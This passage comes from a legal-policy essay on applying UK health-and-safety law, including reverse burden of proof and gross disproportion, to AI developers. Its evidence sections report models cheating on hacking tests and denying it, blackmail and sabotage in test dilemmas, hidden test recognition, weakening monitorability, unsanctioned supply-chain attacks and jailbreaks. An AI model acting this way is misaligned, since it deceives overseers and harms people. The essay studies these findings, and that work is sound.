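The draft checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is valued at £8,200. After applying a factor of 10, the drafters concluded that it might be reasonable to spend about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, the same method would give £8.2 million. The result therefore depends mostly on the estimate of likelihood. Pipeline operators still use the method, and UKOPA's *Application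 of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) updated the value they put on a life. But they can base their estimates of likelihood on decades of leaks and fires, while AI developers have no record of catastrophes to use.

### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard would have cost a frontier developer £50 million in the year after it released a model. The catastrophe it was meant to prevent would kill 10,000 people. At £2 million for each death prevented (HSE used about £1.65 million in 2008), the harm comes to £20 billion. Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophe was in that year, and their estimates of how much of the risk the safeguard would have removed range from 5% to 80%.

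With a disproportion factor of 10, the cost is grossly disproportionate if the safeguard's benefit is less than £5 million. The table's last column shows what would happen if the developer could refuse any safeguard whose cost exceeded its benefit.

| Chance of the event | Benefit of the safeguard | Result with a factor of 10 | Result with a factor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £10 million to £160 million | Developer loses | Developer wins if the safeguard removes less than 25% of the risk |
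| 1 in 1,000 | £1 million to £16 million | Developer wins if the safeguard removes less than 25% of the risk | Developer wins |
| 1 in 10,000 | £0.1 million to £1.6 million | Developer wins | Developer wins |

With a factor of 10, the developer loses at a chance of 1 in 100 even if the safeguard was nearly useless, and wins at 1 in 10,000 even if it was excellent. The burden of proof can change the verdict only if the chance is 1 in 1,000. The developer then has to show that the safeguard would probably have removed less than a quarter of the risk, and it loses if the jurors cannot decide. Whether it can show this depends on how well anyone can measure what an AI safeguard does.

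The choice of factor could matter as much as the evidence. HSE's nuclear specialists used a factor of 2 for low risks to the public. If a court accepted that figure in the 1 in 1,000 case, the developer would win however good the safeguard was. But HSE expects the duty-holder to justify a smaller factor, so the developer would have to argue for it.

The example also assumes that the jury has settled on the chance of the event, which experts in a real trial would probably dispute more than anything else. Suppose the developer proves that the chance was probably 1 in 10,000, but the evidence leaves a one in ten possibility that it was really 1 in 100. The average, weighted by how likely each estimate is, is about 1 in 900. If the court asks which estimate is more likely to be right, the developer wins. If it uses the average, the verdict depends on the safeguard again. The average seems the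 better measure because it takes account of the possibility that the danger is much greater. HSE's preference for cautious assumptions also supports using the average, but a defence lawyer could fairly reply that, on the balance of probabilities, the developer only has to show that its estimate is more likely than not to be right.

Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, would reject the whole table. He argues that estimated probabilities of rare industrial disasters are guesswork and can be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that lawyers would be unwise to rely on them in court. He prefers a reasoned argument about each hazard and the measures that control it. If he is right, the developer suffers most, because it has to show how little risk a precaution would have removed. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE similarly told inspectors to apply the precautionary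 principle where serious harm was plausible and the evidence was too uncertain to rule a measure out on cost.

### Whether the disproportion must be "gross"

The courts might not apply a factor at all. Elliott and Appleby argue that the word "gross" has no proper basis in law. The judges in *Edwards* had too little evidence to weigh the risk against the cost, so they never applied the test. When the House of Lords considered the phrase "reasonably practicable" in *Marshall v Gotham* a few years later, none of the judges used the term "gross disproportion". In 2011 Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute.

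Elliott and Appleby also think that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil claim. They suggest valuing a life at about £0.5 million in criminal cases, against £1.5 million in civil ones. On that basis, with no disproportion factor, the developer in the example would win every time, because even a safeguard that removed 80% of a 1 in 100 risk would be worth only £40 million. They derive the lower figure from the prosecutor's duty to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. That argument is weak under section 40, because the prosecutor does not have to prove what was reasonably practicable.

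The government is now reconsidering the test for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent panel commissioned by the Prime Minister, found the case law inconsistent. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that ministers amend the law so that the only test is whether a measure is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon had proposed a test that was the same in substance, according to Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025). 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) includes a warning that this change could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act.

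In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government made a narrower promise to define "grossly disproportionate" for employers in the nuclear industry. It aimed to finish by the end of 2026, but the wider programme has fallen behind. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress by late September.

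For the developer in the example, lowering the disproportion factor from 10 to 1 has the same effect as making the catastrophe ten times less likely. A legislature that borrowed section 40 for AI would do well to state in the law how large the disproportion must be. Otherwise, a reform meant to make power stations cheaper could also weaken the duty on AI developers.

### Delay as a precaution

Delaying a release clearly counts as a precaution. Asquith included time in the sacrifice to be weighed against the risk, and HSE lets a duty-holder count the business it loses while it closes a plant to install something safer. It is harder to determine how large a sacrifice a delay would be.

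HSE distinguishes production that a company loses from production that it only postpones. An oil company that stops work to repair a platform can sell the oil later, so it can count little more than the interest on the postponed income and any extra running costs as the cost of stopping. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would earn £100 million a month in profit for a year until its successor replaced it, and that more testing would delay the model's release by two months. If the successor still arrives on schedule, the developer loses two months of sales, and the delay costs £200 million. If the successor is also delayed by two months, the developer makes those sales at the end of the year, and the delay costs about £10 million in interest at 5%. With a factor of 10, the law would require the testing only if it was worth at least £20 million in the first case, or at least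 £1 million in the second.

Developers would say that a model is unlike oil because it loses value as rivals catch up. That is a good argument, but the developer would have to prove it with its own sales figures and release plans. HSE also expects a company that cites lost production to show that it could not have done the work during planned downtime. An AI developer would likewise have to show why it could not have run the extra tests while preparing the release.

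Never releasing the model is harder to fit into the test. On a literal reading of section 40 it might count, since a company that withholds a model has done more to prevent harm. But HSE's guidance is generally about how to make an activity safer, rather than whether it should happen. HSE accepts that some risk will remain unless the activity stops, and the withdrawn guidance on hazardous sites treated shutting the plant as different from an ordinary precaution.

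Even if a jury did consider withholding the model, the developer would seldom have to do it. If withholding the model in the example would cost £5 billion in profit and remove all the risk, the developer would have to withhold it only if the chance of the event was at least 1 in 40. A prosecutor would do better to argue for an intermediate measure, such as vetting customers or removing the model's most dangerous biological knowledge, which might prevent much of the harm for far less money.

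Developers also say that if they hold back, a less careful rival will release something worse. Even if that prediction is correct, it would probably not help them much in court. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance, a duty-holder could take account of risk that a precaution shifted to other people, but only as far as the duty-holder controlled that risk, and a developer does not control its rivals.

### Lost benefits to the public

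The draft checklist limits costs to those that fall on the duty-holder. If a two-month delay postpones a new medicine, the developer can count the fees it would have earned from the drug company, but not the harm to patients who waited. Yet every reduction in risk to the public is weighed against those costs. This imbalance matters little when the product is sweets, but it leaves out much more when the product is a general-purpose technology that may benefit many people who never pay for it.

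A different approach may be emerging. The Ministry of Defence (2019) includes lost defence capability among the costs of reducing a risk. This is only a partial precedent, because defence is the ministry's own job and the loss therefore falls on the duty-holder as well as the public. The Taskforce's proposed test goes further and would require a court to consider whether a precaution "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". An AI developer could then ask the jury to weigh medical research and economic growth against the danger.

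If the law ignores such benefits, it could punish a company for releasing a model that saved more lives than it put at risk. If it admits them all, the developer can argue that speculative cures outweigh the speculative risk of a plague, and a jury has no good way to compare the two. A narrower rule would count only other risks to health and safety, so the jury would at least be comparing lives with lives. For example, a filter that blocks a doctor's question about treating a poisoned patient creates a risk that the developer controls. HSE's withdrawn guidance already allowed for that kind of offset.

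### Harm with no upper limit

When the feared event is human extinction, the most a developer could be required to spend depends heavily on how likely extinction is, and nobody has data that could distinguish a one in a million chance from a one in a billion chance. At £2 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth £16,000 trillion. A safeguard that removed 1% of a one in a million chance of extinction would be worth £160 million, and with a factor of 10 the developer might have to spend up to £1.6 billion on it. If the chance were one in a billion, the limit would fall to £1.6 million.

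That calculation counts only people alive now. Some philosophers would also count everyone who would otherwise have been born, and there is no agreed limit to that number. If the value of preventing extinction has no limit, any safeguard that reduces the risk at all is worth any price. "Reasonably practicable" then just means "practicable", and the developer could never safely release anything, because it could always test for another month.

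HSE's accounting conventions would keep the total finite. Under the draft checklist, duty-holders discount future health benefits at up to 1.5% a year, so a life saved next year counts slightly less than one saved now. About 130 million babies are born each year. Counting each missing birth as a death, for ever, and discounting at 1.5% adds roughly £17,000 trillion, which only about doubles the total. But HSE designed these conventions for things like chemical plants, and the checklist's drafters were wary of any analysis that ran beyond 50 years. Many philosophers also reject the idea that a life matters less because it comes later. It is also doubtful whether the 1974 Act protects someone who is never born.

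A legislature could avoid the problem by setting a maximum value for the harm. Any figure would be arbitrary, but developers would know it in advance, and the jury would not have to settle a dispute in moral philosophy.

### Risks that nobody should run

The opposite problem is that the test can excuse a very serious risk if reducing it further costs enough. Suppose the developer in the example has adopted every other safeguard, and the model still has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10,000 people. The only way to reduce the risk further is to withhold the model, which would cost £5 billion. Removing the risk is worth £200 million, or £2 billion with the factor of 10, so the cost is grossly disproportionate and the jury should acquit.

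HSE avoids this result by treating some risks as intolerable, and a company must reduce those almost regardless of cost. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* contains the same principle, that some risks are too serious to permit, whatever the economic consequences.

The ceiling depends on whether the law measures the risk to each person or the risk of the whole event. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE treated a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable for an individual. It also proposed that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the deaths in the example's 1 in 1,000 case were spread evenly over the UK's population of nearly 70 million, each person's risk would be about one in seven million, well inside the acceptable range. Measured as a single event, the same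 catastrophe would have five times the maximum tolerable chance.

HSE's policy, recorded in its withdrawn guidance on hazardous sites, was not to enforce reductions in risks that were intolerable only for society as a whole. A rule for catastrophic AI harm could not copy that policy, because many of the risks the rule is meant to control would be of that kind.

The ceiling also has less legal force than it appears to. Miller points out that the legislation does not mention "tolerable" or "broadly acceptable" risks. Those terms come from HSE's policy. HSE is revising its guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change those principles. Under section 40, the jury would have to decide only whether doing more was reasonably practicable. The cost-benefit test would not lead jurors to conclude that a company can always reasonably refrain from releasing something so dangerous, though some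 might feel that it can.

A legislature that wanted to cap the risk of catastrophe would have to write a separate prohibition on exceeding a stated limit, with no exception for the cost of staying below it. Section 40 would not apply to that offence, so unless the new law provided otherwise, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the chance of a catastrophe had been above the limit.

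## How uncertain evidence about safeguards would count

In the invented example of the £50 million safeguard, the experts' estimates of how much risk it would have removed ranged from 5% to 80%. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the verdict depended on whether the true figure was above 25%. The published evidence on real AI safeguards would not help an expert narrow the range of estimates much.

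A developer on trial today could offer four main kinds of evidence: tests of its misuse filters, tests of what its model can do, results of safety training, and records from monitoring the model after release. Some developers already gather much of this in one place. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview covers how people use the model, experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and the model's abilities, such as keeping secrets.

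### Tests of misuse filters

Researchers test a misuse filter by looking for "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of such requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

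The same tests show that some filters have improved a lot. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one system and more than seven hours to get past those of the other. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company put into them.

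More recently, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It ran the same attacks against each model, using several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It found none for two of the models, and put the likely cost of finding one at more than $14,000. It found one for each of the other two for under $300. FAR.AI called the better result "not a certificate of safety" because it had tested only a selection of attacks and assumed an attacker who made little effort.

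These results would help a jury rank different developers' filters, but not judge how far a filter reduced the chance of a catastrophe, which is what the developer has to show. To estimate that, an expert would also need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, and whether the answers they got would be correct and usable. AISI warns that its measure does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

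A filter that takes an expert seven hours to defeat might stop almost every amateur but barely delay a well-funded group. An expert who thinks most of the danger comes from amateurs could reasonably estimate that the filter removes 80% of the risk, while one who worries mainly about organised groups could estimate 5% from the same test.

### Tests of dangerous capability

A developer might argue instead that its model was not very dangerous, so a further safeguard had little risk to remove. Capability test results depend heavily on the task. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with and without AI in a real laboratory. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment, compared with a group that had only the internet.

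A model's low score on a capability test is weak evidence for the defence unless the tester tried hard to get a high one. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave to one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI accepts that its results may generally understate what models can do. Models can also underperform on purpose when told to, although AISI had not detected any doing so unprompted.

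High scores can also mislead, because a score obtained by cheating does not measure the skill the task was meant to test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that AISI had tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Another difficulty is that testers often switch the safeguards off. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both of OpenAI's models broke into a mock company network that the institute had built without deliberately planting a weakness. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards and warned that the results did not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Such testing is a sensible way to find out how dangerous a model could be, but the developer would still have to prove separately what difference its safeguards made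 for the public version.

### Results of safety training

Safety training is meant to make a model behave well even where no filter is in place. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effects of such training carry over to new situations. They placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could achieve its goal through blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

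The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

A developer could truthfully tell a jury that its training had cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 1%, a fall of about 95%. The prosecutor's expert would then ask whether misbehaviour had also fallen on other tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They called this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common in general.

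Another method did carry over. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which an AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. This achieved the same improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model also did best in the audits.

There is other evidence that training can generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already had good public tests for those faults, whereas a developer charged over a catastrophe may be dealing with a fault nobody had thought to test for.

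Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was more pessimistic about Anthropic's experience, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Together, these findings suggest that a good score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations the developer has not checked separately.

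Even a perfect score may be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes this to the model's improved ability to recognise a test. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the same model's near-zero rate of blackmail to Anthropic having trained it on dilemmas like those in the test. In unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models.

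A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs of test recognition that the model had not mentioned. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, the tool picked up such recognition more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of these the model never mentioned it. The tool also gave readings of up to 4% on ordinary use, so a figure only slightly above 5% is weak evidence that the model recognised a test.

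### Monitoring after release

A developer can also watch what its model does in use and step in when something goes wrong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

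Lindsey writes, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. He adds that OpenAI has reported a similar decline between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A developer that measured its monitor on last year's model therefore could not assume the result still held for this year's.

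AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows how much a monitor may have to catch. AISI gave the model simulated hacking exercises and recorded whether it went beyond its instructions. In 29.2% of the simulations, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI found that earlier OpenAI models did this less often.

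AISI had turned off the classifiers designed to block such activity, so the developer would need a second figure for the share of attacks those classifiers stop. If they stopped 99%, an attack would still get through in about 0.3% of runs, compared with nearly 3% if they stopped 90%. In court, that difference in catch rate could matter more than the 29.2%.

Records from real use are also limited to the problems somebody noticed. Anthropic's first search of its test transcripts in 2026 missed one of the four break-ins. A developer that relies on a clean record would have to show that its search would probably have found any serious problem.

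### Why a clean test proves little about rare failures

Suppose a safeguard has the same chance, *p*, of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians often ask how high *p* could be before a clean result became less than 5% likely. The answer, known as the 95% upper bound, is about 3/*n*. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.)

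If a developer runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the safeguard must fail no more than once in a million attempts, that bound is a thousand times too high, and the developer would need about three million trials without a failure to meet the target. A safeguard that failed once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times too often, would still pass the 3,000-trial test about 74% of the time.

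Section 40 requires the developer to show only what is more likely than not, so it could fairly object to the 95% standard, which is a scientific convention. But 3,000 clean trials would fall short even on the easier standard. If every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, those trials make it more likely than not that the rate is below about 1 in 4,300, which is still more than 200 times the target. On the same assumption, the developer would need about 700,000 clean trials to meet the target.

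Anthropic reviewed its hacking exercises and found break-ins in about one of every 23,500 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have shown no break-ins about 88% of the time.

The 3/*n* rule also makes assumptions that favour the developer. It assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers keep searching until they find a request that works, rather than choosing requests at random, and then they can share it. Testing 3,000 versions of much the same request also provides far less evidence than testing 3,000 different ones. And if the model can recognise a test, even millions of clean trials may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

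Engineers in other dangerous industries rely on more than clean test results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much existing work on frontier AI for treating a system as safe because its developer could not find a problem with it. They compare this with aviation, where the case for an aircraft's safety rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on testing without a crash.

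It would therefore help a developer to explain why its safeguards should work, as well as showing that they passed their tests. At present it could give only a partial explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why several of their own methods work, and that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

### Who bears the doubt

Uncertainty about whether the developer's safeguards worked counts against the developer. The less certain it is that they worked, the more risk may have remained for another precaution to remove.

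Suppose, in the invented example, that the chance of the catastrophe without any safeguards would have been 1 in 100, and that the developer used a filter but not the £50 million safeguard. If the filter removed 99% of the risk, the remaining chance was 1 in 10,000, and the developer could refuse the extra safeguard however good it was. If the filter removed 90%, the remaining chance was 1 in 1,000, and the verdict would depend on how good the extra safeguard was. If the filter did almost nothing, the developer would lose. To win without arguing about the extra safeguard, the developer would have to persuade the jury that its filter was close to 99% effective, and the tests described above would not establish that.

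Doubt about a safeguard that the developer left out can help or hurt its defence. It helps because a jury may well think it unreasonable to expect a developer to spend £50 million on a measure that nobody has shown to avert any risk. The developer could call an expert to say that the measure was unproven and would probably have achieved little. If the jurors accepted that as more likely than not, the developer would have met its burden.

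A developer that proves only that nobody knows whether a safeguard would have worked has not met its burden, because it has not shown that the safeguard probably would have failed.

The choice between the likelier estimate and the average matters here too. Suppose that, in the 1 in 1,000 case, there was a 70% chance that the extra safeguard would have removed 5% of the risk and a 30% chance that it would have removed 80%. The likelier figure is below the 25% threshold and would lead to an acquittal, but the average is 27.5% and would lead to a conviction.

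An untested safeguard that cost £50,000 instead of £50 million would pass the test if it removed just 0.025% of the risk, and a developer would find it very hard to prove that the benefit was smaller than that. The rule would therefore push developers to adopt cheap safeguards of doubtful value, but it would be much less clear whether they had to adopt expensive ones.

The prosecutor could also argue that the developer should have tested the safeguard before rejecting it. Testing a safeguard often costs much less than fully adopting it. In the experiments by Yueh-Han and colleagues, each attempt to correct a fault took about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. Those were small research models, and a test on a frontier model would cost more, but a developer that had never run one would have difficulty explaining why it could not.

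The same uncertainty has the opposite effect at the first stage of the trial, when the prosecutor must prove a material risk beyond reasonable doubt. A series of 3,000 tests without a failure may well give a jury reasonable doubt about whether a model is dangerous, even though it does not prove that the model is safe. If the prosecutor proves the risk with other evidence, such as the developer's own finding that the model could help someone make a weapon, the test results become much less useful to the defence.

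A reverse onus could also encourage the wrong kind of evidence, because a developer that expects to have to persuade a jury has a reason to prefer safeguards that produce impressive numbers. In Kutasov and colleagues' study, training a model on dilemmas like those in the test would have produced one of the most impressive numbers but no improvement in the separate audits. A court could reduce this problem by giving little weight to any test the developer had trained its model to pass.

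### When the developer does not know either

The judges in *Davies* partly justified the reverse onus by assuming that the accused knows the facts of its defence. An AI developer knows what it did, but it may not know whether a safeguard it rejected would have prevented the harm.

The case for a reverse onus is much weaker when nobody has the evidence needed to judge the safeguards. Putting the burden on the side that has evidence gives it a reason to produce it, but if neither side has any, the burden only determines who loses. A developer could then be convicted because the science was immature, even if it had disclosed everything it knew.

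Counsel in *AH Ltd* accepted that a court could fairly place a burden on someone who pleads ignorance of relevant facts within a regulated activity. But he argued that this did not justify making the accused prove an objective state of affairs, and he said that reasonable practicability was one. The Court of Appeal did not decide whether that distinction was sound. It may make little practical difference in an ordinary workplace, where an employer can usually find out whether a valve would have prevented a scald, but it could decide a case about an untried AI safeguard.

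The accused is also less likely to be the only party with the relevant expertise in an AI case than in a case about a small workplace. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems and could provide a prosecutor with expert witnesses. But its knowledge has limits, because much of its work on safeguards depends on partnerships with the developers.

The best reply to the objection is that the developer chose to build the system and can choose what to measure. Before release, it decides who can test the model and for how long. If it does not know how a safeguard performs, it may have decided not to find out, and a rule that excused such ignorance would reward developers for testing less.

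Developers also often know more than they can prove. In August 2026 Anthropic traced the Claude break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, so it could not have claimed complete ignorance, though it could not have predicted the particular incidents from those descriptions.

How much outsiders know also depends partly on what the developer discloses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing a good deal in August 2026 that it did not have to disclose, but his praise assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst. A prosecutor could not safely assume this of every developer.

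The reply works less well for things that nobody could have measured. It is fair to blame a developer for not running 3,000 trials, but perhaps not for failing to run three million realistic ones on a model that may recognise a test. Some measurements are also dangerous to make. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. The institute resumed most of its testing only after tightening its security.

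For these questions, the only part of the reply that still applies is that the developer chose to build and release the model. That is a respectable reason for resolving doubt against the developer, and people who think frontier AI is extremely dangerous will find it sufficient. But it goes well beyond the reasoning in *Davies*. In effect, it means that a company should not release a model unless it can show that the model is safe. A legislature that believes this should say so openly rather than leave a jury to infer it from a rule about proof.

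A legislature that wanted to stay closer to *Davies* could divide the burden. The developer would have to prove what it did, what it tested and why it was not reasonably practicable to find out more. If it succeeded, the prosecutor would have to prove that a further safeguard would have reduced the risk enough to justify its cost. Developers would still have a strong reason to investigate, but they would not be convicted for failing to answer a question that nobody could have answered at the time. Convictions would also be harder in the cases where the science is least developed, which may include the most dangerous ones.

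## How changing industry practice would set the standard

What a developer could have known or done at the time depends partly on what its rivals knew and did. If most of them already run a second misuse filter, a developer that runs only one will struggle to persuade a jury that adding another was not reasonably practicable. Its defence is much easier if none of them do. AI companies change their safeguards every few months, so under a reverse onus the legal standard could change almost as fast without new legislation.

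### The noise in the knitting factories

The leading case on how far a business can rely on common practice is the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011). Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971. For 18 years the noise there was about 85 decibels over a working day, and it slightly damaged her hearing.

A 1972 government code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels for noise lasting eight hours a day. (The scale is logarithmic, so 90 decibels carries about three times the sound energy of 85.) The code warned that its limits were not guaranteed to remove all risk, because some people's hearing is more sensitive. A later internal memo at Pretty Polly, another employer in the case, estimated that 10% of people who worked in 85 decibels for 40 years would suffer hearing damage, compared with 21% at 90 decibels. Ear protectors would have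 helped, and the trial judge found that their cost did not justify failing to offer them.

Mrs Baker ultimately lost, even though employers knew of the risk and had a cheap precaution. She had sued for negligence and under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. As under section 40, the employer had to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, and a breach was also a crime. The Court of Appeal held that her employer should have provided ear protectors by January 1978.

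The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two. The majority held that whether a workplace is safe depends on the general knowledge and standards of the time. A reasonable employer could rely on the 1972 code until the late 1980s, when the terms of a stricter European directive became widely known. The judges then allowed two years to put protection in place, so the average employer was not in breach before 1 January 1990.

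Lord Kerr, dissenting, pointed out that the same code had warned employers that some workers were still at risk below 90 decibels. An acoustic engineer had testified that he advised clients on complying with the code, rather than on avoiding foreseeable harm to their workers. Lord Kerr thought the clients should have asked about that harm. An AI company's safety team could easily make the same mistake by checking only whether a model meets the company's published policy, and not whether it could still hurt people.

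The average employer's date did not apply to everyone. Pretty Polly and Courtaulds, the large textile group that owned a third employer, Meridian, understood the danger below 90 decibels by the beginning of 1983. Courtaulds had even campaigned against a European proposal for a lower limit, on the ground of cost and not because it thought the noise harmless. With two years to act, both companies would have been in breach from the start of 1985, five years before the average employer. (The workers who sued them got nothing, because none could show that the job had damaged their hearing.)

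Lord Mance would have treated all the employers alike because, in his view, the two larger companies had only formed a more cautious opinion of publicly available facts. The other two judges in the majority did not agree with him on this, so the earlier date stood.

### How much protection common practice gives

Under *Baker*, a business cannot excuse itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Lord Mance described respectable general practice as only one factor, whose weight depends on the circumstances. The judges all accepted a 1968 test under which an employer may follow a recognised practice that has worked for a substantial period without mishap, unless the practice is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date with it.

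Lord Dyson added that following an official code might not be enough if heavy lobbying had weakened the code, the whole industry had become fatalistic about the danger, or the science had moved on. All three are plausible in AI. There are also few AI safeguards that have been in use for a substantial period.

*Baker* could still weaken a reverse burden. The majority required the worker to prove that her workplace was unsafe by the standards of the day before the employer had to prove anything. O'Leary argued in *Factory fit* that this ruling made the reverse burden unlikely to matter in practice. He was not neutral, having been one of Mrs Baker's barristers, but his point is a good one. If a court read an AI duty in the same way, a developer that followed common industry practice could win without having to prove that it could have done no more.

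The 1974 Act is less open to that reading, because section 3 refers to "risks", and after *EGS* a risk can count even if nobody had noticed it. But Lord Mance thought it would be strange if the older Act were stricter than the 1974 one, so a defence lawyer could still try the argument. The drafters of an AI duty could rule it out by stating that industry practice is relevant only to whether more was reasonably practicable, where the developer has the burden of proof.

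### HSE's minimum

HSE starts from accepted practice when it decides whether a business has done enough. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines "good practice" as standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when applied properly in the right kind of case. They may come from official guidance, technical standards or a trade body, and HSE will also accept an unwritten practice if it is well established across an industry. "Best practice" usually means a standard above the legal minimum.

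A common practice qualifies as good practice only if its scope is clear and it takes account of the risk to society as well as to individuals, and of what the precautions cost and achieve. HSE would not have to recognise a single week of testing as good practice just because most frontier developers released their models after a week.

A business that follows relevant good practice may not need to compare risk and cost itself. HSE expects it to show that the practice is relevant and up to date, which may be difficult for a developer whose safeguards were designed for last year's models. Where one accident could harm many people and accepted practice does not fully cover the case, the business must also look for further measures. In such cases HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable, which would count against a developer whose main defence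 was that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

The duty to review continues after the business has made its decision. HSE accepts that it may be unreasonable to rebuild an old plant to the standard of a new one, even when every new plant has a particular safety feature. For AI, the cost of upgrading an existing model would vary greatly with the safeguard. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a better filter without retraining the model. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model that customers already use may require retraining and retesting it.

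If no good practice exists, the business has to work from first principles and apply the gross disproportion test to every option. Much of frontier AI safety is still at this stage. For example, no accepted standard exists for showing that a model behaves as well in use as it does when it recognises a test. A developer would have to justify its own choice of method on that point, and could not defend itself by saying it had followed the usual one.

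### Codes with legal force

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* also allows HSE to approve codes of practice, which have a special effect in criminal trials. Before approving a code, HSE must consult and get a minister's consent. It may approve all or part of a code, including one that someone else wrote.

Breaking an approved code is not itself an offence. But under section 17, if the accused failed to follow a code provision relevant to something the prosecutor must prove, the court must treat that matter as proved. The accused can avoid this only by satisfying the court that it complied with the law in some other way.

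Section 40 already makes the accused prove that more was not reasonably practicable, so section 17 would be most useful for what the prosecutor must still prove. Suppose an approved code required any model that passes a stated biology test to have a misuse filter of a stated strength before public release, and a developer released such a model without the filter. If the court considered that provision relevant to whether the developer exposed people to a material risk, it would take the risk as proved, and the jury would not have to decide whether a one in a million chance of a pandemic is "material". The developer could still show that it had controlled the risk differently, perhaps by selling access only to vetted laboratories.

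HSE goes further than section 17 and says that following an approved code is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. This gives a careful business some certainty, but it makes a weak code more harmful.

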